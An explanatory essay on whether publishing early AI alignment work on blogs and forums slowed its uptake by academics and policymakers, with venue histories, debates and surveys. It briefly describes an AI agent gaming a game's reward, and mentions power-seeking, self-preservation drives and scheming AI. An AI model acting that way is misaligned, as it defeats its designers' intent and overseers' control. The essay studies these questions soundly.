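# Informal publication and the mainstream uptake of AI alignment ideas

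## Where early alignment ideas were published and how that could limit their uptake

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Designers can rarely specify such a goal exactly, so they give the system a stand-in, such as a score to maximise. A capable system may satisfy the stand-in while missing its purpose. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to earn points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting bonus targets without finishing the race. The larger worry is about systems far more capable than people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examined the argument that such systems, if they had faulty objectives, would plausibly have reason to seek power over humans in order to achieve them.

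Much of the early writing on AI alignment appeared on blogs, forums and organisations' websites, without formal peer review. Many people believe that this informal publication kept academics and policymakers from adopting the ideas. This is plausible but hard to check, because the early field was also unusual in other ways.

### Venues since 2000

In January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was posting essays to mailing lists for transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human limits through technology. Yudkowsky's own list, SL4, covered superintelligent AI and related subjects. Its first message appeared on 6 February, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That year Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013,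 according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry of that name.

Blogs came next. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers at Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality that began in November 2006. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the initial material for LessWrong, a public discussion forum. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, activity there peaked in 2011–13 and fell to its lowest point in 2016–17, after many core members had moved to other projects or their own blogs.

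The institute also produced papers, and its publication record is more mixed than its reputation suggests. MIRI's own publication list has 23 entries for 2001 to 2011: seven working papers, two preprints (papers in academic form made public before or without review), three book chapters and eleven conference papers. The first journal articles on the list date from 2012. After that, MIRI relied heavily on a numbered series of technical reports, publishing ten in 2013 and eleven in 2015. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford that closed in 2024, published a similar series from 2008 onward, alongside books and journal papers.

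Around 2015, alignment researchers gained a specialist site, the Agent Foundations Forum. The LessWrong team replaced it with the Alignment Forum, which opened in beta in July 2018 and launched fully on 29 October. Funders then published long reports. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much alignment research, employed both Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) shared a forecasting study on LessWrong and asked readers not to circulate it widely in forms such as key graphs on Twitter, partly because it might contain errors. Some of the limited spread of informal work was therefore intended by the author. Carlsmith's report is dated April 2021 and reached the preprint server arXiv in June 2022. Its reviewers included academic philosophers, but the foundation itself recruited them.

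Several early statements of alignment ideas appeared through formal channels. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, used the now familiar example of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2003 paper in a conference volume. Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. In 2016 six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released the preprint "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which restated part of the subject as machine-learning problems, including reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designer did not intend) and safe exploration. The same year Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its researchers published at the main machine-learning conferences.

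### Why the Alignment Forum was a forum

In their launch statement, which the EA Forum reproduces in its entry on the site, the founders of the Alignment Forum wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal. In 2018 they thought an online forum was more promising because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They wanted to coordinate researchers who were spread across many organisations and took quite different approaches, and to bring in new researchers. The maintainers made the case again three years later in *Welcome & FAQ!*, citing immediate publication, ratings by many readers and easy sharing by link. They also called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not yet settled on shared methods.

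All of these aims concern people already in the field or trying to enter it, and none involves persuading a professor or civil servant with no plans to join. The July 2018 post *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* described some of the community's needs as best met by a "semi-private forum", where anyone could read but only invited members could post and comment directly. By 2021 the site had about two thousand posts and between 50 and 100 full members. The founders got the fast discussion they had wanted, but a site could provide that and still do little for readers elsewhere.

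### From post to journal

Venues can be roughly ranked by how much review a work gets before its release. At higher-ranked venues, more people check the work, the checkers are more independent of the author, and the wait is longer. The waits below are typical but vary a good deal.

| Venue | Who checks the work before release | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post | Moderators look at a newcomer's first contribution; otherwise nobody | Minutes |
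| Alignment Forum post | Nobody, for members; for others, a decision on whether the post fits the site | None, or up to three days |
| Technical report | Colleagues, or reviewers whom the organisation picks | Set by the organisation |
| Preprint | Server moderators check topic and scholarly form, not correctness | Days |
| Workshop paper | A few volunteers, usually with a light touch | One or two months |
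| Machine-learning conference paper | About three or four reviewers, many of them authors of rival submissions | About four months |
| Journal article | Reviewers whom an editor picks for their expertise | Several months to two years |

Most checking on the forums happens after publication, through comments and votes. *An Alignment Journal* (2026), written by the planners of a new alignment journal, describes feedback on forum posts and preprints as extremely uneven, with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular pieces. It also says that workshops filter poorly, conferences rush their reviewers, and traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature.

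The same text can appear in increasingly formal venues over time. According to MIRI's revision record, Nate Soares released "The Value Learning Problem" as a technical report in January 2015. He edited it in March 2016 for a workshop at a major AI conference, and an academic book reprinted it in 2018. "Racing to the Precipice", a model of competition between AI developers, began as an FHI report in 2013 and later appeared in the journal *AI & Society*. Such histories are useful evidence of how venue affects uptake, because the idea and the authors stay the same while the venue changes on a known date.

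### The barrier claim

The barrier claim is that outsiders would have adopted alignment ideas sooner or more widely if the ideas had first appeared in peer-reviewed academic work. Luke Muehlhauser gave an early full statement of it in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011), written about the Singularity Institute (SIAI), which he later directed. After reading what he estimated was 80% of the literature on machine ethics, he concluded that on the most important issues the field had not caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking from around 2001. He suggested this was partly because the institute had never published in an established peer-reviewed journal, and so had not shared its advances with academics in their own language.

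The claim that informal publication limited the uptake of early alignment ideas depends on what would have happened if they had been published formally. A testable version is that when two releases of the same idea match in content, authorship and date and differ only in venue, the peer-reviewed one will reach more people outside the field or reach them earlier. If matched releases do equally well, this claim is wrong.

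"Adoption" also needs defining, because there are four levels of it. The lowest is knowing of an idea, which surveys can measure. The second is citing it, which shows in reference lists. The third is building on it, as when an outsider designs an experiment or a proof around the idea. The highest is acting on it in policy, for example through a law, a standard or a research budget. People can skip levels. An official may act on an idea from a briefing without citing anything, and a researcher may build on a forum post but cite the closest respectable paper instead. Informal publication could easily limit citation without limiting use in policy, so evidence about one level does not settle the question for another.

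### How a venue could block uptake

The simplest obstacle is that academics look for earlier work in databases of indexed publications, which mostly leave out forum posts. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, ran into this problem when they measured the field. They tuned their search terms on Scopus until about 90% of the sampled results were relevant, then ran the same searches in Web of Science and Google Scholar. Nearly nine in ten of the documents they found were conference papers or journal articles. Yet they warned that a considerable amount of interesting work was on preprint servers, in blogs and in the comments under blog posts, which they thought made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. They did not measure how often reinvention happened.

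The web may work better than a journal for readers who do not start from a database. About three weeks after making the case for journals, Muehlhauser posted the case against them in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. His first reason was that website articles seemed to have had more attention and more positive impact than their journal counterparts.

A reader who finds a post may still hesitate to cite it. The argument came up in a June 2012 LessWrong debate, *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI* ("Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's early term for aligned AI). One commenter supposed that academics writing for journals would rather cite a journal article than a paper on a website. Another added that an idea needs to enter the academic literature only once, after which it can persist there independently. If that is right, informal publication only delays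 citation until someone writes the first paper.

The preference has exceptions. A commenter on Muehlhauser's counter-case had just read a Rutgers University philosophy dissertation that named John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's unreviewed "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) as its three inspirations, and discussed "Creating Friendly AI" at greater length than the other two. Juric and colleagues themselves took their division of technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance from a blog post, the first item in their reference list. But the post came from DeepMind's safety team, and the name of a well-known laboratory may have given it some of the credibility that a journal's name would.

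Career credit matters most when researchers decide whether to build on an idea. *Blogging scholars*, in Physics Today, reports that Diane Harley studied the norms of 12 academic disciplines and found little sign that young, technically adept scholars were bypassing traditional journals, because they would not get hired or tenured without publications in the right ones. A junior academic who spends a year developing an idea in forum posts has little to show a hiring committee. Staff at alignment nonprofits did not face this pressure. Muehlhauser said in the 2012 debate that the institute would walk away from a journal that wanted 30 hours of revisions with no real improvement to the paper. The two groups therefore had different reasons to write papers, and it was sensible for each to keep publishing as it had before.

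The language of early alignment writing could also limit its uptake. Muehlhauser's example was "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean that someone who wants a diamond and chooses box A, wrongly guessing that the diamond is there, really wants box B. Philosophers already had a large and precise literature on this idea, under names such as "informed desires". Yudkowsky also used "extrapolation" both for correcting a mistaken belief about means and for changing what a person ultimately wants, which philosophers treat separately. The paper uses "muddle" where a philosopher would write "inconsistency", and it cites nothing. All this made it hard for a specialist to tell which parts were new.

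Other early texts assumed that readers had already read dozens of linked posts. Even willing readers struggled. One newcomer started in late 2021 with the first series the Alignment Forum recommended to beginners, and later told the maintainers that it was a confusing introduction.

Jargon depends only partly on the venue. The 2012 post's author pointed out that the institute could write clear, well-referenced blog posts if it chose to. Muehlhauser replied that this might take much more effort than it seemed, and that anyone who had made the effort might as well publish the result as a paper. Jargon should therefore count towards the barrier claim only to the extent that reviewers and editors would have made authors fix it.

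The last obstacle is that informal publications lack the signal of quality that peer review provides. Muehlhauser argued that many smart, busy people decide what to read partly by whether the authors bothered to pass peer review. Famous scientists receive supposed unifications of quantum theory and relativity every month and need a quick way to discard them. A commenter on the 2011 counter-case thought the habit was justified because reviewers can often tell whether an author has misdescribed rival positions or reviewed the literature selectively, while readers from neighbouring fields can't easily do so.

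The 2012 post questioned whether peer review was the real obstacle. It suggested that most people who said they would ignore unreviewed work would probably have found another reason to ignore the reviewed version. When asked for examples of busy people who used peer review as a filter, Muehlhauser said he could not yet share the evidence. Earlier in the debate, in a discussion of who had joined the community through Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's papers, he had named Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who came to existential risk through Bostrom's journal article "Astronomical Waste". These two cases show that a formal paper can draw people in, but not that a web essay by Bostrom would have failed to do so.

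### Rival explanations

Four other things could account for slow uptake, and each tended to accompany informal publication.

The content of early alignment writing, and not only its venue, may have limited its uptake. It dealt with machines that did not exist and catastrophes that nobody had observed, and plenty of academics might have dismissed it in any journal. FHI's *Archived Papers* page explains that some papers became technical reports because they were too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interest for a journal. Informally published work was therefore less marketable from the start, and a plain comparison of citations to posts and papers will exaggerate the effect of venue. Better evidence comes from showing different readers the same text under different labels, or from following one idea as a post is rewritten as a paper. However, authors often cut the most speculative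 parts when they rewrite a post, so if the paper is much tamer, a rise in citations may reflect those cuts.

Most of the early authors also lacked academic posts. In the 2012 debate, the critic argued that academic prestige comes mainly from affiliation with elite universities, so papers would do little for people without such an affiliation. Muehlhauser replied that "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", a referenced academic chapter from the institute, looked much less "crankish" to him than the institute's "Creating Friendly AI", although none of the chapter's authors had an elite affiliation either. An experiment that varied the byline and the venue separately could test whether other readers react the same way. Without an experiment, the most useful evidence is how people receive blog posts by professors and reviewed papers by unknown authors. The mathematician Grigori Perelman posted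 a proof of the Poincaré conjecture to arXiv in 2002 and 2003 without sending it to a journal, and experts took it up at once. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether anyone would have noticed if Perelman had been "some guy" with no reputation.

Distrust of the community is harder to separate from the effect of informal publication, because peer review might itself reduce distrust. Muehlhauser hoped that journal articles would make the institute's views look "less cult-like". The two explanations still predict different outcomes. If readers objected to the people, reviewed papers by known LessWrong members should have met the same resistance, and the same ideas should have fared better when someone with no ties to the group restated them, even informally. Asking academics for their reasons is of limited help, because those who distrust the community may find it more polite to say that the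 work isn't peer reviewed.

Finally, researchers had little to experiment on, because before about 2020 no general-purpose system was capable enough to show most of the behaviour that alignment writers worried about. Timing is the best way to test whether this or the choice of venue limited uptake. If the lack of capable models was the obstacle, interest in posts and papers should have risen together after the releases that made the concerns concrete, such as ChatGPT's in November 2022. If venue was the obstacle, interest in each idea should have risen after that idea appeared in academic form, whenever that was. Ideas that reached academic form well before 2020 are the most informative, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is the obvious example. It put the subject into academic form and machine-learning vocabulary, had authors from leading laboratories and universities, and covered problems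 that researchers could study on small systems. Because it came out as a preprint, peer review cannot explain any later rise in uptake, but the other changes came together, so their effects are hard to separate.

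## What alignment researchers and academics say about the divide

In 2023 the machine-learning academic David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, reopened the argument that Muehlhauser had begun in 2011. He posted on LessWrong a stylised account of a few conversations from the year before, in which he had urged people in the "non-academic AI safety community" to write up their work and submit it to machine-learning venues. He used the term mainly for people around LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He excluded researchers at universities and at the large AI companies.

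Alignment researchers gave Krueger three reasons for not publishing, which Celia Ford later quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were all busy and nobody wanted the job. Krueger answered that strangers might have valuable expertise, especially now that progress in AI was making mainstream researchers take the risks more seriously, and that people who couldn't write papers could learn or hire help. When they still pleaded lack of time and energy, he concluded that the problem was incentives, and that funders should perhaps make their money conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can find, follow and judge. He also suggested, in what he called a cynical thought, that not publishing builds a moat around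 one's research, because newcomers have to talk to the people already in the area and no better-trained rival arrives to criticise the work or make it obsolete.

Krueger knew both groups well, but he was reconstructing a handful of conversations about why insiders didn't write papers. He assumed that academics would have read and used the papers. Most of the people who replied to him argued about why insiders didn't write papers, and only a few had anything to report on whether academics would have read and used them.

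### Whether papers would displace research

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, disagreed with Krueger at the greatest length. He separated three activities: figuring things out, explaining them to people already worried about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and explaining them to machine-learning researchers. Academics who share the worry, such as Krueger and the staff of Russell's centre at Berkeley, constantly do the third, and Byrnes expected them to continue whatever forum writers did. He thought that getting results into a conference would at least halve how much some people did of the other two, and that the loss would be larger if aiming for conferences changed what they chose to study. He compared this to climate science, where he would want modellers to spend most of their time modelling, in their own jargon, while other people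 write the popular books.

The halving was a guess, not based on time records. Byrnes also concedes more to the barrier claim than he first seems to. He expected good ideas to "trickle out" through sympathetic academics and through curious outsiders who gradually learn the jargon. Ideas that spread this way arrive late, and a few intermediaries decide which ones spread at all. Byrnes argued that the delay would do less harm than the loss of research.

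He also doubted that a paper was the better way to reach academics. He argued that anyone who can write a machine-learning paper can write a blog post without alignment jargon in a fraction of the time, and that the post is about as likely to be widely read. If academics want something citable in a familiar style, a preprint provides that without peer review. As evidence, he said that he had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time research, but was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas in detail than if he had spent the same outreach time on journal articles. He wrote posts for neuroscientists, emailed researchers for comments when a post discussed their work, and sent authors questions about their papers. Some told him that he might be the first person to have read the paper closely, apart from their collaborators and the referees.

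That last detail is good evidence that publishing in a journal does not guarantee readers. The comparison is weaker, because Byrnes knew which neuroscientists he had talked to but could only imagine the ones an article would have reached. His emails may also explain his success better than his posts do, and sending them with an article attached might have worked just as well. He said only that neuroscientists knew his ideas, which is the lowest level of uptake, not that they cited or built on them. David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive and had a PhD. Manheim thought early-career researchers without one would struggle to be taken seriously unless they had a more legible record.

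The commenters also argued over Robin Hanson, who by one count had about 100 academic publications, two big books and some 3,000 blog posts. One thought the posts had obviously mattered most, arguing that not one in a hundred people strongly influenced by Hanson could name his first article on prediction markets. Comparing one author's work in two venues removes differences between authors, but Hanson's standing as an economics professor may have helped his blog. The commenter also wasn't talking about influence on other economists, who may well know the article.

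### Whether individuals publish too little

Manheim's main argument was that researchers deciding whether to write a paper consistently undervalue it. Most of the benefit of a publication goes to people other than its author, which makes it what economists call a public good. Suppose a paper takes time and effort worth *c*, benefits its author by *b*, and benefits everyone else by a total of *B*. The field gains whenever *b* + *B* > *c*, but an author who considers only the personal return writes the paper only when *b* > *c*. Papers for which *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *B* therefore go unwritten even though they would have been worth writing. A researcher who sincerely reports that papers aren't worth the trouble can be right about the personal return while underestimating the return to the field.

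This is standard economics, and it shows that authors will write too few papers if nothing offsets the effect. The size of the shortfall depends on *B*, which is large only if outsiders would read the papers and use them, and the two sides disagreed about whether they would. The public also loses if a month spent on formatting delays a result that others could have used, and Byrnes was already considering the benefit to the field when he judged the trade a bad one.

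Manheim's reasoning applies to clear writing in any venue, and he said something close to this himself. He thought people wrote sub-par forum posts and could reach outsiders with clearer ones for far less extra effort. He also endorsed starting with a preprint, which has many of the benefits without the burden of review. His argument therefore supports writing for outsiders more than it supports peer review in particular.

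He gave a different argument for review itself, writing that researchers can easily mistake their work for progress when reviewers would quickly demolish it, either because it duplicates literature they don't know or because they haven't thought it through. Researchers in natural language processing have made the same complaint about newcomers to interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Better ideas may spread further, but rejecting a duplicate reduces the number of alignment papers and may not affect mainstream uptake at all.

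### Cost, competition and speed

Several commenters rejected the moat explanation. One believed people who said they didn't rewrite their work for academia because their time was better spent elsewhere. The commenter thought these people might be right, or might be exaggerating how much time it takes because the process is boring and frustrating, but found either more plausible than a wish to avoid rivals. Krueger answered that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. He said people had created a moat whether they meant to or not, and would have had more reason to write for academics if they had faced more competition.

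His theory fits poorly with the fact that anyone with a link can read a forum post, while many journals charge for access. Another commenter argued that authors who publish only on LessWrong are more exposed, because somebody else can write the idea up and collect the citations. If anything keeps rivals out, it is the jargon and unwritten background, which keep out other readers too.

The effort of writing papers only partly explains why some researchers don't write them. Those who say that all the useful people are already colleagues expect no benefit from a paper, and would not write one even if it were easy. Not knowing how to write papers is mostly an obstacle to the first one. Two commenters suggested that specialists could convert forum posts into papers for a living, which would help authors who lack time or skill, but not those who think they already reach the right readers. Krueger's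 funding condition could sway both groups, but one critic pointed out that thousands of people are already paid on condition that they produce legible work, and asked what another dozen would add. Another commenter blamed culture, particularly Yudkowsky's "grudge against academia", which they said had spread well beyond his own institute. The hours that authors have logged while converting posts are better evidence of the effort involved than any of these impressions.

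The commenter who had defended the stated motives agreed with Krueger about what to do. In a later reply, the commenter wrote that the plan had always been to do the research first and communicate it when the time was right, and that "now we are out of time so the time is right".

Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same sense of urgency. Ford's article, from around the end of 2025, quotes Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center. Hilton said that someone who expects artificial general intelligence within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research non-profit FAR.AI, said that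 people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens.

A preprint would satisfy Hobbhahn but not the researcher Hilton described, because someone still has to write it. Gleave's observation holds for machine learning as a whole, so it can't explain a gap between alignment and the mainstream. These points explain little about the early years, because a delay of three months, or even two years, is small next to the decade or more between Yudkowsky's first essays and wider academic interest.

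Internal review may discourage company staff from publishing blog posts as well as papers. A former OpenAI employee described to Ford an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read both for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look, the employee said, and researchers who expected to be refused wondered why they should start. The source was anonymous and spoke about only one company.

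### What mainstream researchers objected to

Some critics object to where alignment work is published. According to *Disciplined iconoclasm*, an essay on the EA Forum, the economist Tyler Cowen once gave the advice "Publish, publish, publish", apparently to people worried about advanced AI. The essay also says that the philosopher David Thorstad, who blogs about effective altruism, has defended academic publishing for the rigour and scrutiny it brings, and contrasted it with overreliance on blogs and forums. Both are academics, and their advice shows what they value in a source, but not what their colleagues would have done with alignment papers.

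One commenter in the 2023 thread ran a crude version of the test by showing LessWrong articles to people who worked in machine learning. Some said they had never heard of the author, and assumed there was a reason for that and that their journals had reasons for rejecting such work. Others said they couldn't even call the text wrong, because it wasn't tied closely enough to code and mathematics for them to judge. The first reaction mixes venue with reputation, while the second is about the writing and content. The commenter gave no numbers and named no articles, so this is hearsay, but it does describe reactions from the relevant audience.

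A mainstream machine learning researcher with an academic background described a similar experience. This researcher had found academic articles frustrating in graduate school because authors often wrote to impress reviewers, but often found LessWrong research even harder to understand. Colleagues who didn't know the safety literature had said the same. Yet the researcher called conference reviewing "atrocious" and recommended posting to arXiv instead. In this researcher's view, alignment work needed academic writing but not peer review. However, a commenter who had just moved from neuroscience to LessWrong thought its publishing structure was far superior, because experts discuss journal articles in private, while the comments under a post are open to everyone.

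The claims themselves put off other readers. In a comment that Ford quotes, Krueger listed ideas that he said LessWrong had historically endorsed without enough support, including that AIs will be "rational agents" and that they might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. He wrote that such claims led some established researchers to place the forum's members at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but are very confident. Reviewers might have made authors defend these claims or drop them, though dropping them would have substantially changed the papers.

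Some academics also distrust the people in the alignment community. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' wariness to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger told Ford that until quite recently most academics had written the whole community off as "very fringe". Researchers who criticised studies of scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, warned of groupthink because a small, overlapping and tight-knit set of authors had written most of the papers.

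The alignment community also filters people by acquaintance. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Ford that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew, because he had to check a stranger from scratch. Joining the Alignment Forum requires earning the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Academics who ignore unreviewed work and insiders who prefer people they know are both avoiding the effort of vetting, and they tend to exclude each other as a result.

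Ford herself concludes that the field gained speed by building a separate ecosystem but gave up academia's guardrails and inherited legitimacy. (She discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.) Adopting academic form may restore less scrutiny than she hopes. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study (a deliberate attempt to make a system fail) of the central claim, and none mentioned one. Navaie was the only coder for this pilot sample, and with so few papers, the true share that mention such a check could be as high as 28%.

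Readers of Transformer replied that much of the criticism was a few years out of date. One wrote that most scholars in MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, now publish at a main conference, and that the rest work on things that do not interest academics. If that is right, the remaining work stays outside the journals because of its subject. *Whose Safety?* (2026) offers some support. Catastrophic risks hardly appeared in its sample of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, almost all from conferences on machine learning and language processing. But a count of accepted papers cannot show whether reviewers rejected papers on these risks or researchers never submitted them.

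Saphra also told Ford that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years. According to Ford, many safety researchers were still avoiding journals during this period. More of them were publishing than before, so formal publication may have contributed to the growing interest, but the timing fits better with the arrival of capable models.

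### A study of the community from outside

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the same community as social scientists in "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. Ahmed explained the article's origin in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024). As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had kept meeting a tightly clustered, not quite mainstream group at AI events. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried began to fund the group heavily, and Ahmed expected the money to increase its influence.

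An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. Ahmed and colleagues traced how effective altruism, the study of existential risk and AI safety came together, and analysed four sites of community building: career advising and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. This list comes from a notice of a talk by Ahmed, published by Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre where several of the researchers worked. They aimed to describe one community in depth and largely left out others, such as AI ethics researchers. Without that comparison, the study can show how ideas spread but not whether they would have spread faster through journals.

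Ahmed and colleagues describe forums as places where producing knowledge and recruiting people reinforce each other. They open with an imagined computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows the debates on the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers posted to the forums in the evenings. An idea can enter a company this way without anyone citing it. They attribute the community's continuing influence on the wider debate about AI to the spread of its members through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. The barrier claim assumes that a document has to persuade an outside reader, whereas in this account the reader joins the community and takes its ideas to work.

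Ahmed and colleagues worried that uptake was too great. They wrote that within about a year these ideas had gained global significance and policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic were turning to the community for solutions, despite published critiques of its ideas and practices. Ahmed told Hendrix that the community's influence on media and policy had been "extraordinarily effective". This is hard to reconcile with a strong barrier to uptake in policy, at least after 2022. It does not show that informal publication helped, because ChatGPT and a large amount of money arrived at about the same time. Funding can increase uptake regardless of where ideas are published. Ahmed said some computer science professors used grants from Bankman-Fried's fund to buy themselves out of teaching and did not look into the ideology behind the money.

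The study appeared in a special issue edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Burrell had asked around for papers about power in AI that had not found a publisher. Metcalf recalled that earlier reviewers had told authors, in effect, not to name power, or had found the papers too negative about the computing community. The contributors then reviewed one another's work, a process Metcalf called unusual and supportive. Metcalf sympathises with the rejected authors, so he is not a neutral witness. The barrier claim assumes that early alignment writers could have got their ideas through review, but his account suggests that reviewers sometimes reject a paper because of what it says about their field.

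### Who is missing from the testimony

Everyone quoted here already knew about the ideas. An academic who searched a database in 2012 and found nothing about alignment would have no complaint to post on LessWrong or tell a journalist. Failing to find the work is the most direct harm that informal publication could cause, but it will almost never appear in testimony. People who read the work and disliked it are much easier to find, so interviews and comment threads make objections to the writing, the claims and the community look more common than they were among academics as a whole.

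People's later explanations may differ from their original reasons. A researcher who never liked writing papers can now cite the pace of AI as the reason for not writing them, and an academic who once thought the subject absurd may remember objecting to the lack of peer review. Neither is necessarily dishonest. Krueger's colleagues stopped calling alignment fringe in the same few years that language models improved, safety funding grew and more safety researchers began to publish. A professor who changed their mind in that period may not know which of these changes persuaded them.

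## Surveys of what researchers knew, trusted and found persuasive

A questionnaire can reach academics who have never come across alignment writing. Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Most of the recipients had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Field added about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and the safety researchers on the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. About 10% replied, giving 111 respondents. Roughly two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and about ten were safety researchers.

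### What researchers had heard of

Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data) and Markov random fields (a way of representing which variables depend on which) are useful comparisons from machine learning. The table gives the share of respondents who knew at least a little about each term.

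| Term | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 67% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | 42% | 37% |
| Instrumental convergence | 37% | 30% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 23% | 20% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 57% | 74% |
| Markov random fields | 59% | 56% |

Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that figure includes only those who knew it at least fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the phrase.

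Specialists often don't know each other's vocabulary. The phrase "Markov random fields" meant little or nothing to 44% of the academics, even though it had appeared in textbooks and reviewed papers for decades. Safety terms were still much less familiar than machine-learning terms that Field considered equally specialised. We would expect this gap if the barrier claim were true, but it could also arise because machine-learning courses teach empirical risk minimisation and rarely teach instrumental convergence.

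The history of the safety terms fits the barrier claim less well. Bostrom described instrumental convergence in a peer-reviewed philosophy journal, *Minds and Machines*, in 2012. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a preprint, made scalable oversight a prominent term in machine learning four years later. By the time of Field's survey, the academics knew the term "scalable oversight" slightly better than "instrumental convergence". Machine-learning researchers are unlikely to read a philosophy journal, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a machine-learning journal might have achieved. But it does show that an idea can be in the peer-reviewed literature for more than a decade without most AI researchers learning its name.

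People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but only 37% knew even a little about the term. Counting people who recognise a term therefore underestimates how many hold the idea, whether they got it from a journal, a film or their own reasoning.

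Field also found that respondents who knew the safety terms were less dismissive of the risks. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, and −0.30 with agreement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. These correlations are weak, though. At −0.23, familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Overall, 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and familiarity with the safety terms had almost no relationship with this view.

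The direction of causation is also unclear. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The ten or so safety researchers, who both know the terms and worry about AI, could by themselves account for a good part of the correlation.

Self-selection could also distort the familiarity figures. If people who knew something about instrumental convergence were twice as likely to reply as people who didn't, the true share among those Field emailed would be about 23% rather than the reported 37%. The true share could also be higher than 37%, if researchers tired of the subject deleted the email.

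### Whether awareness has risen

In February and March 2022, some months before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers. Gates found 92 of them through 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, and the other five through recommendations. While 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, only 41% had heard of AI alignment. In Field's later survey, 70% of the academics knew at least a little about the alignment problem, a higher bar than having heard of it.

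The two samples differ, but a gap of almost 30 points is probably too large to be noise. Awareness seems to have risen sharply between early 2022 and Field's survey, which appeared in January 2025. The barrier claim could hold even if journals did not cause this rise, but the timing of the rise better supports the idea that academics started paying attention when capable models arrived.

Even so, AI researchers can be surprisingly unaware of neighbouring debates. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes asking 38 people in the conference hall at NeurIPS in late 2024 what "AGI" stands for. Only 63% could say "artificial general intelligence", and wrong guesses included "Amazon general intelligence". With such a small sample, the true figure could plausibly be between 47% and 77%, and some people may know the concept but not the acronym. But large AI companies and newspapers had been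 using the term for years, so informal publication can't explain why over a third of these people didn't know it.

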